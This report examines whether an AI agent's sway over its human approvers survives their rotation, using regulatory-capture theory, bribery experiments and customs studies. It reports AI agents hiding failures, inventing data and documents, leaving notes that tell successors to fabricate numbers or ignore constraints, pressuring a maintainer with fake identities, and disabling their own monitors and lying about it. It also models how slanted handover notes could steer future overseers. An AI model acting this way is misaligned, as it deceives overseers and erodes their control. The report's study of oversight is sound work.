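# How an AI's influence on its human overseers can outlast their rotation

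## What rotating overseers is meant to achieve, and three ways influence can remain

An AI agent carries out long tasks by taking actions on its own, such as moving data, changing software settings or spending money. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo, so many organisations require a person, called an overseer, to review them first and approve or refuse them. Overseers who work with one system for a long time may gradually adopt its judgements about what is safe and necessary. One remedy, also used in banking, auditing and public administration, is to replace overseers on a schedule. Rotation works only to the extent that the AI's influence leaves with the overseer, and there are reasons to think some of it remains.

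### An overseer's working day

An agent might run a company's computing infrastructure (its servers, storage, network rules and access permissions) with nobody looking at most of what it does. In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, advises companies to sort an agent's actions by risk. Under this scheme, the agent can read data without approval, but it needs one reviewer's approval to make a low-risk change and stricter approval to delete data, move money or write to outsiders.

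The overseer, then, receives a queue of requests. Each shows a proposed action and, if the company follows the advice, the agent's reasoning, the data behind it and the likely consequences. The overseer approves or refuses, and the software records the name, the time and the decision. If nobody answers within a set period, the request goes to a second reviewer or to management, or the software blocks it. A reviewer can sometimes also approve a pattern of operation once, so that later operations matching it go ahead without review. AWS calls this standing permission a persistent trust grant.

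These requests are hard to judge well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an approver has to track the agent's plan, earlier actions and current state, and foresee what might go wrong, while the material arrives faster than anyone can read it. Attention also declines over many requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. Much of what an overseer knows about the agent's work comes from the agent's own account. Such accounts can mislead, and Mitchell and colleagues advise checking an agent's summaries against the raw logs of what it did.

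A control regime is the set of rules, permissions, checks and staffing under which an organisation oversees an AI system. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for operational measures taken before or while a system runs, and "oversight" for review after the fact or at the level of policy. By their definition, someone who approves requests in real time exercises control. This report uses the broader and more common definition, which counts that person as an overseer, because it is simpler. Manheim and Homewood's warning applies under either definition: some organisations put a person in the loop only to meet a formal requirement, in a system that nobody designed to act on that person's judgment.

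### Capture, and four ways to arrive at it

The word "capture" comes from the study of regulation. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Here, capture means that an overseer's judgment serves the overseen system instead of the overseer's mandate, whether or not anyone intended it. This definition drops intent because an agent whose training rewarded approval might write requests that win approval without planning to, and the overseer's judgment would be just as distorted. The drawback is that a definition without intent is easier to satisfy, and Carpenter and Moss insist on intent because they think observers already diagnose capture much too readily.

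They also treat capture as a matter of degree, which applies well to AI oversight. A weakly captured regulator does less good than it should, but more than having no regulator would. Similarly, someone reviewing an AI's infrastructure work could catch every clumsy deletion and still approve each request for wider access without much scrutiny.

Several different things can bring an overseer to this state. The most obvious is bribery, in which the overseer knows what the mandate requires but does something else for private gain, such as cash or the prospect of a job.

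Friendship can influence an overseer without any payment. In an interview with the online publication ProMarket, the law professor James Kwak describes "cultural capture", in which regulators favour people they know socially or see as their own kind or as higher in status. The same article recounts an internal review of bank supervision at the New York Federal Reserve, begun in 2009, in which a number of people thought that supervisors had deferred too much to the banks, though nobody appears to have paid the supervisors to do so. It is unclear whether a reviewer can feel anything like this towards software. But Kwak adds that the more technical the subject, the more readily a regulator accepts what the interested party says about it, and this closely fits infrastructure work.

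A reviewer can form a habit without having any opinion of the AI. After approving four hundred server restarts, none of which caused an outage, a reviewer will probably only glance at the next one.

Persuasion is the awkward case because overseers are supposed to change their decisions when they hear good reasons. Being persuaded by a bad argument feels the same as being persuaded by a good one. Kwak thinks that many financial regulators before the 2008 crisis sincerely believed that deregulation was right. Attempts to persuade an approver can also be dishonest. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which an AI agent invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code. The maintainer refused. The institute had switched off some safety filters and allowed open internet access, and it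 cautions that a few events under such conditions do not show how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

These routes to capture differ in how easily their effects pass from one person to the next. A bribe influences only the person who took it, so the briber has to start again with a successor, and the same is mostly true of a friendship. Colleagues can pick up a habit by working alongside someone who has it. An argument is the easiest to pass on, because anyone can write it down and give it to someone else.

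### Rotation, mandatory leave and separation of duties

Rotation is the scheduled replacement of overseers after a fixed term. The international ethics board for accountants (IESBA) gives the usual reason for it in its *Long Association Close Off Document*, which is that a person who stays on one client's audit for a long time may lose objectivity and professional scepticism through familiarity or self-interest. The same passage concedes that understanding the client is fundamental to a good audit, and rotation can sacrifice some of that understanding. Public agencies rotate staff on similar grounds. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes the policy as a guard against "cognitive capture", in which regulators adopt an industry's way of thinking without noticing.

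Mandatory leave is a required absence during which somebody else does the job. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) tells banks to keep employees in posts such as trading and wire transfer away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks, with no electronic access to their work. Another employee must process the absent person's daily work, and the absence must last long enough for all pending transactions to clear. The guidance's stated reason is that most frauds and embezzlements need the wrongdoer's continual presence. For example, a trader who hides a loss has to keep hiding it, so two weeks away gives the loss time to surface.

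Separation of duties divides a task so that no one can misuse the system alone. *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example that whoever authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. An organisation can define the conflicting roles in advance or enforce the division when the system is used, as with the two-person rule. For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues recommend a version in which the overseer never benefits from the agent's output passing review.

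All of these measures assume that the person is the source of the problem. Rotation removes the person permanently, leave removes them for two weeks, and separation keeps any one person from having enough power to do harm alone. This assumption is sound for embezzlement, but it fits an AI system less well, because the reviewers change while the same agent keeps writing the requests, the explanations and possibly the records.

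Some older evidence also counts against the assumption. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) studied Australian nursing-home inspectors and found three separate attitudes that people lump together as capture: identification with the industry, sympathy with the particular problems of the homes, and a lack of toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough, while those who hoped for a future job there tended to show the other two attitudes. The paper concluded that capture is more a product of the situation than a lasting trait of the person. If so, a newcomer to an unchanged situation will face the same pressures as the person who left.

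The study does not settle the matter for AI, because an AI agent cannot offer an inspector a career, and the attitudes that Makkai and Braithwaite measured explained little of how strictly inspectors enforced the rules. But they also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency over time. Turnover therefore does not reliably make a group of overseers more independent, since its effect depends on who leaves.

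### Four reviewers and one agent

In a hypothetical company, four reviewers, A, B, C and D, approve requests from the AI agent that runs the computing infrastructure. The company replaces one reviewer each quarter, so once the rotation is established, each reviewer serves for a year. E replaces A after the first quarter, F replaces B after the second, G replaces C after the third, and H replaces D after the fourth.

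By the fifth quarter, all four original members have left. H, the newest member, never worked with any of them, although E, F and G did. By the eighth quarter, no one on the team has worked with any of the original four, so on paper the rotation is thorough.

D leaves as H arrives, so the two never share a shift. D passes information directly to H through a handover note, meaning any document that a departing overseer leaves for a successor. In this company the agent drafts the note from its logs, and the departing reviewer corrects and signs it. That detail is an assumption and does not describe a known deployment, though a busy reviewer would have an obvious reason to let the system that holds the logs write the first draft.

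Suppose the agent regularly asks for temporary administrator rights over the storage system to clear out old backups. In the first quarter, the reviewers ask every time why it needs the rights and for how long. By the fourth quarter, they approve such requests in under a minute. When H arrives at the start of the fifth quarter, all four reviewers who used to ask those questions have left, and H took no part in the shift to quick approval. There are three ways H may still end up approving just as quickly.

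**Documents.** H reads in the handover note that storage requests are routine. H has not yet judged any, so the note becomes the starting point for every later judgment, and people tend to adjust too little from a starting point (psychologists call this anchoring). The note may have this effect without containing anything false, simply by leaving out the two occasions when the agent kept its rights for longer than the job required.

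**Approval norms.** An approval norm is a team's shared, often unwritten sense of which requests are routine and which need scrutiny. Even if H never opens the note, H still sits with E, F and G, watches them clear storage requests in under a minute, and learns from them which requests deserve a second look. The team can keep following the norm when nobody present remembers how it began.

**The people who write the rules.** A policy-setter decides the rotation schedule, the approval rules or the AI's permissions. Here that is the head of infrastructure, who does not rotate. After a year without a refusal, the head moves storage rights into the class of actions that need no review. H then has nothing to judge, however independent H may be. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives a hospital example with a similar division of roles. A radiologist overrides a single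 AI output, while a governance committee decides which groups of patients the hospital uses the AI for. Replacing the radiologist does not change the committee's decision.

A reviewer who grants a standing permission can also end up setting policy. AWS notes that a trust grant moves human judgment from each request to the moment of the grant. If D issued one for storage rights in the fourth quarter, D in effect wrote a rule for H. AWS therefore advises companies to limit each grant to a specific command or resource, keep it revocable, and either exclude riskier operations or have someone reconfirm them at set intervals.

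To let H judge storage requests afresh, the company would have to make a different change for each path. Withholding the note would stop only the influence that passes through documents. Replacing all four reviewers at once would end the norm, unless somebody had written it down, but would leave the head's rule in force. In a real company the paths would also reinforce one another, because the log of quick approvals is both a source for the next note and the head's evidence for relaxing the rule. Carry-over is the share of a shift in judgment that remains after the people who held it have left, and any of the paths can contribute to it.

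### Agreement is not capture

H may approve storage requests quickly because D did, and D may have been right. If the requests really are harmless, the team was wrong to question them at first and later learned to approve them quickly. H then inherits that knowledge with little effort, and if the company erased it, each newcomer would have to discover it again. Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) go further in *Tripartism*, arguing on purely theoretical grounds that some forms of capture are desirable and that rotating personnel hinders useful cooperation as well as corruption.

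So a successor deciding as the predecessor did is weak evidence of anything. Carpenter and Moss make a similar point about regulation, that an industry may benefit from a rule by coincidence, by someone's mistake, or because the rule serves the public and also happens to suit the industry. They ask anyone who alleges capture to give a falsifiable account of the public interest, demonstrate a shift away from it, and show that the industry acted on purpose and caused an appreciable part of the shift. Even without the requirement of purpose, this is a demanding test for H. Somebody has to establish which storage requests H should refuse under the mandate, show that H approves them, and trace a good part of the error to the agent. A high approval rate that stays level when reviewers change doesn't establish any of these things.

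There is no known field study of human overseers being rotated around an AI system. The existing proposals mostly have other aims. Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving people between tasks, or between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, chiefly to prevent fatigue and over-reliance, but they do not test the idea. Idowu and colleagues propose rotating AI models and automated oversight agents, not people. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from studies of auditors, officials, clinicians and laboratory volunteers. In much of it, the influence came from another person, who could offer money or a job but could not draft every page the next overseer would read.

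## What rotation removes: evidence from bribery experiments

The argument for rotation comes from the economics of repeated dealings. A trader who pays a customs officer to overlook an undervalued shipment cannot sue if the officer fails to deliver, so one of them has to go first and trust the other. If they expect to deal again next month, both have a reason to keep the bargain, because the officer wants the next payment and the trader the next favour. Moving the officer to another port removes that reason. U4's *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a literature review from an anti-corruption research centre, adds that rotation also makes offering a bribe riskier, because a trader cannot predict whether an unfamiliar officer will take the money, return the favour or report the offer.

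Bayar (2013), in *Staff rotation, connection building and intermediaries in corrupt transactions*, put the argument into a mathematical model. A client wants an illegal service worth Z in each period, such as the yearly renewal of an undeserved licence. To get it, the client must first spend an amount E on befriending the official. Once the client has spent E, the official is tempted to demand the whole value of the service as a bribe, and a client who foresees this never starts. Repetition solves the problem for them, because a client whom the official squeezes once will not come back. If every official is corruptible and nobody gets caught (the full model allows for honest officials and for penalties), the official does better by keeping the bargain when

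Z × δp / (1 − δp) ≥ E / p

Here p is the chance that the official is still in post in the next period, and δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that people give to next period's money compared with this period's. The left side is the value of the service from the next period onwards, discounted for delay and for the chance that the official has gone. The right side is the cost of the friendship, scaled up because the official may leave before delivering anything. Rotation works by lowering p. For example, if the friendship costs as much as one period's service is worth and δ is 0.95, the bargain holds only if the official has at least a 64% chance of staying each period.

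### Abbink's bribery game

Corruption is hard to measure in real offices, and governments often introduce rotation just after a scandal, when everyone is being careful anyway. For these reasons Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, took the question to a laboratory at the University of Bonn. He used a game from Abbink, Irlenbusch and Renner (1999), in *An Experimental Bribery Game*, in which one player has the role of a firm and another that of a public official. The instructions called them player 1 and player 2 and never mentioned bribery. Each round has four steps:

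1. The firm decides whether to offer the official between 1 and 9 talers, the laboratory's currency. Making an offer costs the firm 2 talers, whatever the answer.
2. The official accepts or rejects the offer. If the official accepts, the firm pays the amount and the official receives three times as much, because a given sum means more to an official than to a firm.
3. After each accepted bribe, the computer draws a lottery. With a probability of 0.3%, it disqualifies both players and wipes out their earnings, which stands for getting caught.
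4. The official chooses X, the honest decision, or Y, which favours the firm. Choosing Y takes 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session.

The payoffs for the two players, in talers, show where trust comes in:

| | Official chooses X | Official chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| No bribe | Firm 36, official 36 | Firm 56, official 30 |
| Accepted bribe of 6 | Firm 28, official 54 | Firm 48, official 48 |

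If the firm pays a bribe of 6 talers and the official chooses Y, both players end up 12 talers better off than under honest play, while the other participants lose 48 between them. But once the official has the bribe, choosing X earns him or her more. The firm therefore pays only if it trusts the official to choose Y anyway.

In the version without rotation, 18 pairs of players stayed together for all 30 rounds. For the version with rotation, Abbink ran three new sessions of 18 people, in which the software randomly matched firms with officials every round within groups of three firms and three officials. The players did not know how small the groups were and could not recognise anyone they had met before.

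Rotation cut the average offer from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and the share of rounds in which the official chose the harmful option from 43.3% to 14.3%. Under rotation, firms offered nothing in two thirds of the rounds. The improvement came from firms offering less and from officials returning fewer favours after an offer; officials rejected offers about as often as before. The evidence for the change in officials' behaviour is weaker. When Abbink compared offers of similar size, officials still returned fewer favours under rotation, but the differences were no longer clearly significant.

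The fixed-pair results came from sessions held four months earlier, so Abbink did not assign people at random to the two versions. But he used the same laboratory, software and payoffs, and the gap is large enough that a slightly different mix of students is unlikely to explain it.

Abbink and colleagues proved that players who only maximise their earnings, and expect the same of others, would never pay a bribe in this game, even in fixed pairs. Everyone knew that the game would end after round 30. A selfish official would keep the money in the last round without returning the favour, so a selfish firm would not pay in that round. The official would then have no reason to return a favour in round 29, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The fixed pairs bribed anyway, so they must have been moved by something less calculating, such as trust or a wish to repay kindness. Repeated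 contact with one person strengthened this motive, and re-matching weakened it. This makes the result somewhat more relevant to ordinary overseers, few of whom would consciously trade approvals for favours.

About a third of the harmful decisions remained under rotation. They came from new corrupt deals that players made with near-strangers in a single round. Nothing was carried over from earlier officials, since officials inherited nothing from one another.

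### Which side rotation discourages

Later experiments agree that rotation reduces corrupt decisions by officials, but they differ on how it affects the people offering bribes. For *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, Bühren (2020) ran bribery games in both countries. Officials in both were more likely to keep a bribe without returning the favour when it came from a stranger than when it came from a regular partner. German firms anticipated this and paid less often and in smaller amounts under rotation. For Chinese firms, the reduction was not statistically significant. According to U4, Bühren attributes this to *guanxi*, a Chinese norm of strong mutual obligation, which may lead firms to expect a return even from someone they don't know. The results suggest that rotation deters bribers only if they believe newcomers will be harder to win over, though a comparison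 of two groups of participants cannot establish that culture caused the difference.

In *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle*, Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2021) used a game in which officials were committed to reciprocating any bribe they accepted, so firms did not risk an official taking the money and doing nothing. Periodic rotation had no effect on the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. Firms went on making offers that rarely succeeded. Fišar and colleagues explain this with a model in which people choose better options more often than worse ones but still make mistakes.

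With rotation, Abbink saw fewer offers and an unchanged rate of refusal, while Fišar and colleagues saw more refusals and no drop in offers. The second pattern is probably the closer guide for AI oversight, because an agent asks for approval whenever its task requires it, whoever is on duty. Any benefit from rotation would have to come from overseers refusing more often. The officials in the game could see that they were being offered money, whereas a request for administrator rights that the agent doesn't need looks much like a request for rights that it does.

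### Rotation in customs offices

Staff rotation is common in customs services, and U4 found some encouraging examples. Moldova moved 168 customs employees in the second half of 2002. After the service rotated 80% of the staff at its office in the city of Cahul, it reported collecting more revenue there in one week than in the previous month. In Kenya, a researcher asked 107 people who worked in customs whether rotation had improved revenue collection, and about 70% agreed. Neither result is strong evidence. The Moldovan figure comes from the service itself and covers one week at one office, when staff may have been on their best behaviour, and the Kenyan figure measures opinion.

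U4 also collected cases in which rotation failed. In Serbia in the 1990s, corrupt networks quickly adapted when the customs service moved officers to other border crossings. In Shenzhen, China, several rounds of rotation did not stop corruption in one customs division, which had copied its bribery practices from other divisions.

Rotation sometimes gave people something new to sell. Customs officers in Benin paid bribes to get lucrative posts, then extracted more from traders, partly to recover what they had spent. In Mexico, a secretary in the customs administration sold the secret rotation schedule to criminal groups, which could then tell which officers were working where. U4 also cites a theoretical warning that corrupt managers can use transfers to punish subordinates who resist corruption. In all of these examples, the weak point is how posts are assigned.

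The most detailed field evidence on that process comes from *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021), which studied import declarations at Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, from 2015 to 2018. The rules required the customs software to assign each declaration to an inspector at random, a close real-world equivalent of Abbink's re-matching. Yet certain inspectors handled declarations from certain brokers, the firms that file for importers, far more often than chance would explain. The assignment of about 10% of declarations broke the rules. These declarations showed more signs of tax evasion than others, but inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to call them fraudulent. The researchers did not observe any payments, but they infer that brokers paid computing staff or the port manager to get the inspector they wanted.

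Customs then handed the random draw to an outside organisation, and the suspicious pairings almost vanished. Within months, however, computing staff found a way to keep some declarations (7.2% of the total) out of the draw. Those declarations went disproportionately to inspectors who had dealt unusually often with the same brokers before the reform. Chalendard and colleagues' findings support the theory, because mixing the partners suppressed the deals while assignment was truly random. They also show the theory's main weakness, which is that people who could tamper with the assignment brought the old partners back together.

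There is less research on the wider effects of rotation. *Cadre Rotation and Campaign Mobilization in China's Anticorruption Enforcement*, which covers Chinese provinces from 1998 to 2013, reports that the proportion of rotated officials had little effect on anti-corruption enforcement, while national policy priorities had a large effect. Enforcement doesn't directly measure corruption, though, because a province with few cases may have little corruption or lax enforcement.

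### When the other party is an AI agent

An AI agent could exchange favours with an overseer even though it has no cash to offer. An agent that learned in training to win approvals might make a cooperative overseer's work easier by answering promptly, writing tidy summaries and asking few awkward questions, and the overseer might respond by scrutinising it less. It is doubtful that rotation would disrupt such an exchange as much as it disrupted bribery in Bonn.

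One difference is the speed of rotation. Abbink's players changed partners after every decision, whereas U4 reports that five years is the most common term in EU customs and border services. Reviewer H, in the hypothetical company described earlier, serves for one year. If H handles 50 requests a day for 250 working days, H makes 12,500 decisions about the same agent. At a typical request, the chance that H will still be there for the next one is about 99.99%. In Bayar's model, this means p is almost 1, so yearly rotation mainly limits how long an exchange can last and does very little to discourage one that brings benefits from one request to the next.

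When H leaves, the agent has to win over a successor, which is the cost E in the model. For a human briber, E consists of visits and small favours. An agent can give every newcomer the same helpful treatment with almost no extra effort, and as E approaches zero, Bayar's condition holds at nearly any rate of turnover. The agent also resembles the go-between in another part of the model, who stays in place while officials come and go. The go-between uses one friendship to serve many clients, which makes corrupt deals worthwhile that no client would attempt alone. Bayar found that fast enough rotation discourages go-betweens too, because they have to keep befriending new officials, but an agent loses much less each time its overseer changes.

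The experiments also changed more than a rotation of overseers would. When Abbink re-matched the players, the official and the firm each got a new partner, and neither knew anything about the other's past. After a rotation, H oversees the same agent that D did, and the agent may have logs of everything D approved.

Experiments on trust suggest that such records matter. Bohnet and Huck (2004), in *Repetition and Reputation*, had 312 people play a game in which one player decides whether to trust another, who can then honour or exploit that trust. When partners changed every round, people offered trust 32% of the time, and their partners honoured it 30% of the time. With a fixed partner, the figures were 59% and 61%. In a third version, partners changed every round but the first player could see how the second had behaved before, and the figures were 43% and 55%. Information about past behaviour,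 without a continuing relationship, thus closed about two fifths of the gap in trust and four fifths of the gap in trustworthiness. Duffy, Xie and Lee (2011), in *Social Norms, Information and Trust among Strangers*, likewise found that trust among changing partners rose when players could see past behaviour, and that longer histories worked best. But they cite an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment in which changing partners drifted towards selfish play even with some information about the past.

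An overseer who reads an agent's long record of harmless actions is in much the same position as the first player in these trust games. The resulting trust may be deserved, and in the games it benefited both players at nobody's expense. Still, because of that trust, replacing D does not reset the relationship, whereas re-matching did in Bonn.

Records can help the agent as well. If it can consult its exchanges with D, it can open with the explanations that D found convincing. Abbink's firms had only their own memories, but they seem to have done something similar. After an official had chosen Y, they offered on average 1.20 talers more in the next round than after an official had chosen X, even though the next official was usually a different person. In fixed pairs, the difference was 3.43 talers. Part of the 1.20-taler difference may not come from learning, because officials rarely chose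 Y without a bribe, and a firm that bribed for several rounds in a row would therefore produce a similar gap.

The bribery games blocked all three paths by which influence might reach a successor. Officials left no notes for one another. They sat in curtained cubicles and learned nothing about decisions in other pairs, so they could not form shared habits by observing one another. Firms could not change the schedule or the rules. This design suited Abbink's aim of isolating the effect of breaking up pairs, but it also means that his figures describe rotation under unusually favourable conditions. Rotation or random assignment did much less in Shenzhen, where practices could spread between divisions, and in Toamasina, where insiders could tamper with the assignments.

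The bribery experiments show that rotation reduces the exchange of favours between two particular people who trust each other or expect to meet again. Of the four routes to capture, this covers bribery and, by a reasonable extension, friendship. The experiments didn't test habit or persuasion, because participants had no long run of uneventful approvals to make them careless and heard no arguments. If D approved storage requests because the agent made life easy for reviewers who did so, replacing D with H would break that exchange, at least until the agent began to treat H the same way. But the experiments give no reason to expect H to decide differently if D approved the requests because earlier ones had gone well or because the agent's reasons sounded right.

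## Why an AI's influence might reach beyond the current overseer

Reasons that persuaded D may well persuade H too, since the same agent writes them. This effect could arise in three ways. Training may have rewarded the agent for winning approval and so reinforced whatever wins it (selection). The agent may simply write clearly, and people tend to adopt the views of whoever explains things to them (side effect). Or the agent may have a goal that outlasts its current task, which would give it a reason to influence its future overseers (strategy). Each would leave different signs, and only strategy requires the agent to consider the future.

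### Training that rewards approval

Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and often judge deployed agents by how many tasks the agents complete and how often users object. Mitchell and colleagues describe how these practices could combine with reviewer fatigue to form a feedback loop. They call the loop "potential" and do not report a case of the whole loop occurring, so each link needs its own evidence.

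The loop starts with approval fatigue, which leads an overseer to accept a rationale as long as it reads fluently.

Next, the developer counts the approval as a success. Careless and careful approvals look the same in the logs, so the training data do not distinguish them. This step depends on a business arrangement that gets the approvals to whoever trains the model. If a company buys an agent and keeps its logs to itself, the loop stops here.

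Training then reinforces the kind of output that came before approvals. Mitchell and colleagues expect this to produce confident summaries, fewer points where the reviewer has to stop and think, and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Related research makes this plausible. Mitchell and colleagues cite a finding that users prefer and trust sycophantic models, which agree with them more often than other people would. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that training on people's ratings of finished responses can push a model to win the rater over by any available means, including flattery, an authoritative tone and leaving things out.

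Finally, the smoother material further weakens the reviewer's scrutiny, so the next batch of approvals is even weaker evidence of what was safe. This link is the least certain, because a plan that is easy to read could also let a reviewer focus on the one step that matters.

This loop can produce inattentive reviewers even if nobody wants them. It is enough that the approval a developer can measure differs from what the developer wants, which is correct action that somebody has properly checked.

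If selection is at work, the change should arrive with a new version of the model and affect everyone who reads its requests, including a reviewer who started that morning. H would then be easy to persuade for reasons unrelated to D's note or the team's habits. This is not strictly carry-over, because H's judgment shifts anew, but an approval log would look much the same. Rotation does little to prevent it, especially if the developer pools approvals from many customers, though it could improve the data slightly if newcomers are more alert and refuse more often.

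### Influence as a by-product of useful writing

An agent could shape H's judgment even if nobody had trained it on approvals. H has to learn an unfamiliar storage system quickly and will probably adopt the categories of whoever describes the system best. In this company, the agent describes it best.

Several studies that Mitchell and colleagues review show how readily this happens. Users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. Experienced programmers assumed that a coding agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct once it passed its automated tests. These shortcuts save time and are often right, but they also let a clear summary influence its readers whether or not it is accurate.

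Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a behaviour can still occur incidentally after an AI's incentive for it is removed. They do not think an AI should be rewarded for keeping people's preferences fixed, since good arguments and new evidence ought to change those preferences.

Influence of this kind should show no consistent bias in the agent's favour. The agent's summaries would lead H to worry about some harmless requests and approve some risky ones, and they would be as persuasive about which disks tend to fail as about the agent's own access rights. A human colleague who wrote equally well would have a similar effect. H's judgment should also change noticeably after a week of working from the raw logs, though it would also do so if the summaries had been deliberately slanted.

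This origin needs the fewest assumptions of the three. However, most of the evidence for it comes from people using AI for their own work, not from successors reading what an AI wrote for a predecessor.

### When an agent gains from shaping its next overseer

An agent's strategy depends on how far ahead its objective extends. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, which developers add up over a stretch of activity called an episode. An episode might be a single request, a whole task or, in principle, several months of work.

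Suppose D oversees the agent in one quarter and H in the next. During D's quarter, the agent can either just do its job or also put effort into making H easy to win over, for example by slanting the handover note. The rewards below are adapted from a test by Krueger and colleagues, in which an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its future self. Each figure is 1 higher than in the original to avoid negative numbers, and this change does not affect the agent's choice.

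| What the agent does in quarter 1 | Reward in quarter 1 (D) | Reward in quarter 2 (H) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its job | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Its job, and work on H | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Working to influence H lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 in the first quarter and raises it by 1 in the second, when H is the overseer. If the episode ends with the first quarter, training never credits the agent with anything that happens under H, so it discourages the effort. If the episode covers both quarters, the net gain is 0.5 and training reinforces the effort. This assumes that the whole effect reaches H. If only a share c of it does, the later gain shrinks to c, and the effort raises total reward only when c is greater than 0.5.

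Carroll and colleagues give an example in which the person stays and his preferences change. A recommendation system can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob dislikes the first dose of conspiracy content, which gives the system a reward of −100, but he likes each later dose, which gives +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so influencing Bob produces a positive total only if the objective counts at least three steps. They also prove a result for simple cases in which a person has two possible states of mind and the change from one to the other is permanent. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than the best average available without it, then causing the change always scores higher under an objective with a long enough horizon.

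Rotation keeps an AI's influence on a reviewer from being permanent, because the next reviewer arrives without the previous one's views. Influence on a standing rule or a team norm comes closer to being permanent. An agent with a long horizon would therefore gain more from influencing rules and norms that outlast reviewers than from winning over any one reviewer, and shortening the reviewers' terms would increase the difference.

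Keeping episodes short is not a fully reliable way for developers to prevent this, as Krueger and colleagues' experiments show. They set up agents to maximise only the immediate reward, and with ordinary training the agents almost always did so. Then they added an outer layer of training, which ran many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many agents now chose the action that led to higher reward later. Each still learned only from its immediate reward, but the outer layer had selected agents that happened to act this way. A vendor that kept the model versions with the most satisfied customers after a year might unintentionally be doing something similar.

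Another common algorithm, Q-learning, sometimes failed even without an outer layer. In three of five runs, it kept choosing to cooperate, which is rewarded later, 80–90% of the time. An agent that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so it is collecting the reward for the previous step, which makes cooperating look better than it is.

These were tiny environments designed to include an incentive for this behaviour. In a larger simulation of a news recommender, the outer layer also made users' interests drift faster and further, but only when the system predicted clicks with more than 60% accuracy. Less accurate systems with the outer layer caused less drift than those without it. If this holds more widely, the absence of such behaviour in a weak model is weak evidence that a stronger model would also lack it.

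Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy that resembles rotation. They moved the learners between copies of the environment so that a different learner benefited from each investment. This worked well in the small tests and poorly in the news simulation. But they rotated the AI systems, whereas a company that rotates its overseers leaves the AI in place to benefit from its own investments.

Carroll and colleagues use clickbait to show that even a one-step objective can reward influence that brings an immediate benefit. An agent under review exerts this kind of influence when it persuades D to approve today's request. A short episode removes the agent's reason to influence H, but D may still pass on to H whatever the agent said to win approval. Longer horizons can sometimes help, because they make later negative consequences count. A reviewer who catches one misleading summary will trust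 the next one less, and an objective includes that loss of trust only if it extends to the later review.

The argument is also about what training rewards, but a trained model might still acquire aims that its developers never rewarded. Its behaviour is therefore better evidence of whether it is strategic. A strategic agent should act according to what it expects to happen next. Its notes would become more slanted as a handover approached, especially those about its own permissions, and less slanted if it had reason to believe the company would retire it at the end of the quarter.

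### What agents have done so far

Agents often hide failure from the people they work for. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 language models 200 tasks, each with a built-in obstacle such as a broken file reader or a nonexistent document. They counted a final report as deceptive if it made the task look more successful than the record of the agent's actions did. When the file reader was broken, the share of answers that did not mention the problem ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. In other tasks, some agents invented the missing document, saved it and reported a successful download. Instructions against such behaviour helped only a little.

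That definition does not require intent, and Guo and colleagues describe the behaviour as emerging when users cannot see what an agent did, not as a learned malicious policy. Strict answer formats also made it more common, so some agents may have failed to report problems partly because the format left no room to do so. The models are now more than a year old, but the results are still what we would expect from selection if training had rewarded answers that look complete. They don't support strategy as an explanation, because none of the tasks included a later overseer.

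A closer parallel to handover is how OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, manages long tasks. Its system condenses the work so far into a summary, and a fresh instance of the model continues from there. According to Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia rejtélyes üzeneteket hagyott az utódainak* (2026), a Hungarian news report, one agent could not find the data for a financial table. In its summary, it told the next instance to make up plausible numbers and to mention the problem only if the user asked. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that notes about concealing mistakes turned up "many" times during the training of one model. While training a later one, OpenAI found 27 notes telling the next instance to disregard its normal constraints. Origo adds that some successors apparently ignored their instructions and at least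 one complied. OpenAI says it has since fixed the problem.

These summaries are handover notes written by one AI instance for another, and some passed on a plan to mislead a human. They are weaker evidence of strategy than they appear, because the next instance was continuing the same task. Hiding the missing data would make that task look finished, so even an AI with no goal beyond the task could have a reason to do it. The 27 notes are harder to explain this way, since freedom from constraints has no obvious use in finishing ordinary work.

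In October 2026, OpenAI described two agents that, while doing ordinary programming work, had weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour by its models. Each considered whether the monitoring should stay in place, then took a routine instruction as permission to weaken it. One of them falsely denied having done so when the user asked. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that, according to OpenAI, the agents may have been overzealous in following instructions or may have a particular tendency to evade monitoring. The company said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

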